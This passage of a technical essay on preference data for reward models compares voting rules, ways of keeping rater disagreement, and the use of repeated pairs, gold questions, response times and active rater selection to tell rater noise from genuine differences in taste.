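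*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines voting with personal reward models. The language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, the developer recruits new people and fits only their individual weights, keeping the features that the reward models share.

Freedman tried this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral concerns she had set by hand. Rewards fitted to each person's comparisons ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. Juries of 30 voted on three questions under four rules. Juries from a single century picked the same winner under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, plurality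 and instant-runoff voting chose one answer, while the Borda and Copeland rules chose another. The choice of rule can therefore decide the outcome when people really differ, though three questions are too few to tell how often this would happen.

Ranked ballots give every juror the same influence, regardless of how strongly they feel or how carefully they labelled. Freedman notes that multiplying all of a juror's weights by a positive number leaves the ballot unchanged, although the size of the weights acts as the rationality parameter when the model fits them. Someone who labelled at random will have small fitted weights that point in an arbitrary direction, but they still cast a full ballot. A jury therefore needs some way to screen its members, which brings back the problem of telling dissent from noise.

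Raters may also lie to influence the result. Park and colleagues propose having raters report a probability for each answer and charging them according to the effect of their report, so that honesty is their best strategy. Such charges could avoid the limits that Kleine Buening and colleagues found, because the classic voting theorem behind those limits assumes there are no payments.

### Majority vote or every rating?

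In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues used real raters to test what happens when developers keep disagreement in the data. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity and four other qualities. About three participants rated each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

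The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, used DPO to train seven language models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with no training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
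| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, even though it also removes the disagreement by leaving one number for each answer. Majority voting may therefore do worse because it discards the degree of people's judgements. If two raters call an answer slightly toxic and one calls it extremely toxic, the extreme rating raises the average but doesn't change the majority vote.

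The amount of data differs too. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while keeping only the unanimous cases leaves about 260, or roughly 15% of the 1,761 cases. The poor result in the last row might come simply from having so little training data.

The measure of success also favors some raters over others. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. If lower toxicity always counts as better, the women's ratings will be judged better by definition. The experiment shows that how disagreement is handled changes the model considerably, but it doesn't show that the change serves everyone better.

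It also reports low agreement on toxicity within each demographic group, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Learning a separate reward for each group, such as one for women and one for men, would therefore still pool people who disagree.

### Questions with a right answer

For some questions, we want a single shared reward. Park and colleagues contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which makes the best phones. People can reasonably disagree on the second question, depending on what they look for in a phone. If they disagree on the first, at least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to estimate who is more reliable.

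A personal reward would do harm here, because the rater who believed that the sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators would get a model that keeps recommending it. Halpern and colleagues mention the related worry that personalisation narrows the information people see and reinforces what they already think. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. A single policy is also the only option when the system doesn't know who is asking.

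Treating differences between raters as noise also uses the data more efficiently on factual questions. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

Most requests mix the two kinds of question. A good explanation of a proof has to be correct, but people differ on how long it should be. The reward-feature model could handle this by splitting the reward in two:

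$$r_h(x,y) = v^\top \phi_{\text{shared}}(x,y) + w_h^\top \phi_{\text{personal}}(x,y).$$

In one model, everyone has the same weights $v$ on features such as correctness, and each person has their own weights $w_h$ on features such as length. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can easily add features for agreed standards like factuality and safety, although they didn't test a version with fixed weights. Under this model, the developer could estimate each rater's reliability using only questions about the shared features, so that a taste for short answers wouldn't lower anyone's reliability score.

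The developer still has to decide which features belong in the shared part. Correctness is an easy case, but refusals, which MultiPref's raters disagreed about, are harder. If the developer gives everyone the same weight on refusals, they deliberately overrule some of those raters, but if the weight varies by user, each user sets their own safety standard.

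## What extra data would separate noise from disagreement?

A careless rater, a mistaken one and one with unusual tastes can all make the same choices. To tell them apart, a developer has to collect more than a single vote on each comparison, and each kind of extra data requires more labels or further assumptions.

### Shared pairs and repeated pairs

Having several raters judge the same pairs puts their rationality parameters on a common scale, so they can be compared. The overlap can be small. Suppose 100 raters make 200 comparisons each. If four raters judge every pair, the 20,000 labels cover only 5,000 pairs. If all the raters judge the same 20 pairs and otherwise work separately, the labels cover 18,020 pairs and every rater still overlaps with every other. But 20 pairs give only a rough estimate of a rater's rationality parameter. With a reward gap of 1 and a true parameter of 1, the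 standard error is about 0.5 even if we know the rewards. The rest of the information has to come from the rater's other 180 comparisons, through the shared reward network.

Having two raters label the same pairs doesn't by itself show why they disagree, so the developer can also show each rater some pairs again a few days later to measure how consistent that rater is. In the table, each careful rater has a rationality parameter of 1 and a reward gap of 3 by their own standards.

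| Rater | Picks the majority's favourite | Repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the majority's tastes | 95% | 91% |
| Careful, with the opposite tastes | 5% | 91% |
| Careful, cares only about an unrelated quality | 50% | 91% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |

A rationality model gives the last two raters the same parameter, zero, but repeated pairs can distinguish them. Suppose a developer repeats ten pairs and accepts anyone who makes the same choice both times on at least eight. About 95% of careful raters would pass, whatever their tastes, compared with about 5% of random ones.

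When a rater compares the same two answers a second time, the answers should appear in the opposite order. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks on the second answer would look perfectly consistent, when a swap would make them contradict themselves every time. The answers should also differ clearly, because an attentive rater who likes both equally repeats a choice only half the time.

A consistent mistake, such as the belief that the sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators, still passes this test.

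### Questions with known answers

Developers can catch that mistake with gold questions, whose right answers they already know. These questions also determine the direction of the reward without relying on a majority, because a rater who gets most of them wrong is unreliable even if all the other raters give the same answers.

The choice of gold questions matters a lot. In the earlier example, eight of ten raters judged by how convincing an answer sounded, while two checked the facts. On gold questions where the right answer also sounds better, both groups score 90%. On misleading questions, where the wrong answer sounds better, the eight score 10% and the two still score 90%. So five misleading questions would expose a problem that a hundred straightforward ones would miss. But to write misleading questions, the developer has to know what misleads people.

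A small set of gold questions also gives only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 58% and 92%. More questions help, but experts have to write and check them, and the raters' answers add no new information for training the reward model.

Testing raters with gold questions works only where there is a right answer. If a developer writes a gold question about how warm a reply should be, the test measures agreement with the developer.

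### What response times add

Neither test can tell a careful rater with a mild preference from a hasty one with a strong preference. Response times can help.

The usual explanation comes from the drift-diffusion model in psychology. A person comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence over time. The running total drifts towards the answer they like better, at a speed $v$ equal to the reward gap, and random noise pushes it around on the way. The person chooses when the total reaches $b$ on one side or $-b$ on the other. A cautious person has a large $b$ and waits for more evidence. The chance of choosing $y_1$ and the average time $T$ are

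$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality parameter of $2b$. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product $bv$. If we double the caution $b$ and halve the gap $v$, the choice probability stays the same, but the average decision time becomes four times as long.

Response times would settle the earlier case in which rater 1 picked A 95% of the time and rater 2 picked B 73% of the time. Three explanations fitted their choices equally well, but they predict very different response times.

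| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Better answer on average | Rater 1's time divided by rater 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality 1, gap 3 for A | Rationality 1, gap 1 for B | A | 0.65 |
| Rationality 3, gap 1 for A | Rationality 1, gap 1 for B | Neither | 5.9 |
| Rationality 3, gap 1 for A | Rationality 0.25, gap 4 for B | B | 94 |

The calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If a rater's noise, preference and caution all double, their choices and response times stay the same, so a person who cares a lot but judges poorly looks like one who cares half as much and judges well. Response times can distinguish haste from a strong preference, but they can't distinguish a lack of skill from a weak preference.

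Machine-learning researchers first used the idea that a quick choice suggests a strong preference to learn from fewer questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied it to algorithms that choose questions one at a time. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), this needed much less data than learning from choices alone. That paper extends the approach to neural reward models, with a loss designed so that small errors in predicting response times don't bias the reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the same idea.

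*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new rater's choices cannot always adapt to that rater's reward, and that adding response times removes this limitation. It assumes $b = 1/2$ for every rater, so a rater's average choice (counting $y_1$ as 1 and $y_2$ as −1) divided by their average response time is exactly twice the reward gap.

### One timed choice from each stranger

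Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, go further and recover the average preference of anonymous raters who each make a single choice. Let $z_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ chose $y_1$ and −1 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the time they took. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, w_b(t_i),$$

where the weight $w_b$ is large for quick choices and close to zero for slow ones. With $b = 1$, an undecided rater takes 1 unit of time on average. A choice after 0.25 units then has a weight of 3.0, one after 1 unit has 0.16, and one after 2 units has 0.004. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weight for which each rater's expected contribution equals their own reward gap.

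In the earlier example, 60% of raters favoured A by 2 and 40% favoured B by 4, so A won the vote although B was better on average by 0.4. If everyone has a rationality parameter of 1, B's supporters decide in 37% less time on average than A's. Their votes therefore get larger weights, and the estimate favours B by 0.4. The impossibility results in the last section concern choices alone, so they don't apply to an estimate that also uses decision times.

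Echenique and colleagues also estimate $b$ from the data, using the fastest responses, but they assume that all raters share the same value. They show that if caution varies, the estimate settles on the lowest value in the group with unlimited data. If most raters have a $b$ of 1 and a hasty few have 0.5, then by my calculation from their formula, a typical rater's weak preference would count for only about a tenth of its true strength. The hasty few would have the most influence, when a developer would want them to have the least. Estimating $b$ separately for each type of task or group of raters would help only if caution is similar within each type or group.

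Reading time is a bigger problem for language models. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, and a 10% difference in reading speed changes the total by 15 seconds, which could easily be longer than the decision takes. The method can subtract a fixed delay, but not one that varies from person to person. For long answers, Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature to the drift. But drift pushes a rater towards one answer, whereas reading delays both choices equally.

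Their test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a small reward today and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the direction of the group's average preference, which had only two components. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate was about 4 degrees off, compared with an already small error of about 6.5 degrees for the Bradley–Terry fit. The target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices. Those fits can't separate caution from preference, so the test couldn't check whether response times separate them correctly.

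Standard preference datasets don't include response times, although a website could easily record them. The data would be more useful if the website also recorded when the rater finishes reading, for instance by revealing the answers one at a time.

### Strength ratings and written reasons

A developer can also ask raters to score how much better one answer is than the other. These scores work well for comparing two judgements by the same person, but raters use the scale differently and may exaggerate.

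Written reasons are the most direct evidence of whether a stable choice is a mistake or a matter of taste. We can check a reason like "this algorithm finds generators", while "I wanted a shorter answer" leaves nothing to correct. Reasons take time to write and read, and we have to assume that raters are sincere and know why they chose an answer. A rater who was persuaded by a confident tone will probably say that the answer was accurate, but even that gives the developer a claim to check.

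### Ordinary users and two unequal models

Most of these checks suit paid raters. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) covers ordinary users, whom a chatbot occasionally asks to choose between two answers. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but the company can't choose what they ask or make them judge a pair twice.

Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

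$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big).$$

The method needs only the number of times each user picked the stronger model. It uses expectation–maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then calculates each user's likely attentiveness and keeps the labels of those who score highest.

The developer has to know $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, or mostly inattentive, with $\eta = 0.2$, if $\mu$ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having experts label a few dozen pairs. They assume that $\mu$ is the same for every user.

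They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the labels from the top 80% of users. The win rates below compare the trained model with the same model before this training.

| Share for the stronger model, $\mu$ | Picked by a user with $\eta = 0.2$ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% | 58% | 64% |
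| 0.74 | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 59% | 59% |

Choosing users by their true attentiveness gave 67% in all three cases. Filtering came close to 67% when the models differed in quality and had no effect when they were equally good, as expected.

But the method can't separate inattention from disagreement. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.74, but a user who reads every answer likes the weaker model's plain style and picks the stronger model only 55% of the time. The formula gives this user an attentiveness of 0.21, and the filter discards their labels. The same can happen to someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because it used one reward model to make the attentive choices for every simulated user, so they all had the same tastes. Cai and Li propose grouping users or accounting for their prompts when $\mu$ varies, which would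 help with the easy questions but not with unusual tastes within a group.

### Comparisons across prompts

Giving raters easier comparisons can also reduce errors. Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts, such as a good explanation of photosynthesis and a poor recipe. Two answers by the same model to one prompt are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because some prompts get better answers than others.

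Suppose raters have a rationality parameter of 1 and the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raters choose the better answer 67.5% of the time. If average rewards vary between prompts as much as rewards vary within one, the gap between answers to different prompts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and raters choose the better answer 72.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing answers across prompts improves accuracy for a wide class of reward distributions. Cross-prompt comparisons also fix the constant in the reward that can otherwise differ from prompt to prompt.

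In one set of experiments, comparisons between answers to different prompts improved best-of-N selection. The gains were largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps about as small as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary datasets might also benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

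But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, and it can score any two answers on one scale. It's less clear what a person's choice between an explanation of photosynthesis and a recipe means. They may choose the recipe because they like cooking, which would add a new kind of disagreement to the data.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use what they know about raters to decide who should judge the next pair. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) picks the rater whose answer is expected to improve the reward model most, assuming every rater's rationality is known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates rationality instead, and weighs how informative each rater is against the rater's fee.

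Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose each pair of responses together with the rater who will compare them. Their model gives each rater a separate rationality parameter for each topic. The algorithm selects the pair and rater that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which makes the region of plausible reward weights as small as possible. It then refits the reward and repeats.

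The most rational rater isn't always the most informative. If two responses differ in reward by $\Delta$, a rater with rationality $\beta$ gives a label with Fisher information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about $\Delta$, where $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. For any nonzero gap, this information approaches zero as $\beta$ grows, because the rater almost always picks the better response whatever the size of the gap.

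| Reward gap | Information from a rater with $\beta = 1$ | Information from a rater with $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

When the gap is large, the noisier rater's label is more informative, because occasional mistakes reveal the gap's size. Liu, Shi and Sun take the theorem as a reason to include people from outside a field, such as non-lawyers on legal questions. But in their model, the outsiders share the lawyers' reward and are only noisier, so the theorem doesn't address the value of a different point of view. If the developer needs only the order of the answers, the careful rater is still better.

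The theory assumes that rationality is known, so for a test on PRISM, Liu, Shi and Sun first estimated it for 14 groups of participants and 22 topics. To fix the scale, they set every group's rationality to 1 on the first topic. With a shared reward, setting it for one group would have been enough. By setting it for every group, they also assumed that all the groups are equally careful on that topic.

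With 5,000 labels, their reward model picked replies that participants had scored 69.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 68.7 when both pairs and raters were chosen at random. With larger batches, the gain was 0.5 points. Choosing only the raters gained 0.6 points with the smaller batches and lost 0.2 with the larger ones. PRISM is also a weak test of choosing raters because it normally has one rater per prompt, so it can't show how another rater would have judged the same replies.

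Active selection can make the confusion between noise and disagreement worse. If a model wrongly treats a dissenter's tastes as noise and estimates their rationality at 0.2, their label on a close pair seems to carry 1/25 as much information as one from a rater at 1. The algorithm will then rarely select them, so it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. Having raters label a few pairs more than once before selection begins would reduce this risk, because it would show that the dissenter answers consistently.

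### Matching the data to the question

| Data | Question it can answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters on one pair | Do these raters lean the same way? | Extra labels for the same pair |
| The same pair shown twice | Is this rater consistent by their own standards? | A clear difference between the answers, and a rater who has forgotten the first choice |
| Gold questions | Can this rater judge such questions correctly? | A right answer, and some misleading questions |
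| Response times | Is the preference strong, or is the rater hasty? | Equally noisy evidence for all raters, and a way to remove reading time |
| Strength ratings | Which of this rater's preferences are stronger? | Steady use of the scale |
| Written reasons | Is a stable choice a mistake or a taste? | Sincere reasons, and someone to check them |
| Answers from two unequal models | Does this user favour the stronger model as often as others do? | A known win rate, and users with similar tastes |
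| Comparisons across prompts | Is this answer better than an answer to another prompt? | Raters who can make sense of the comparison |
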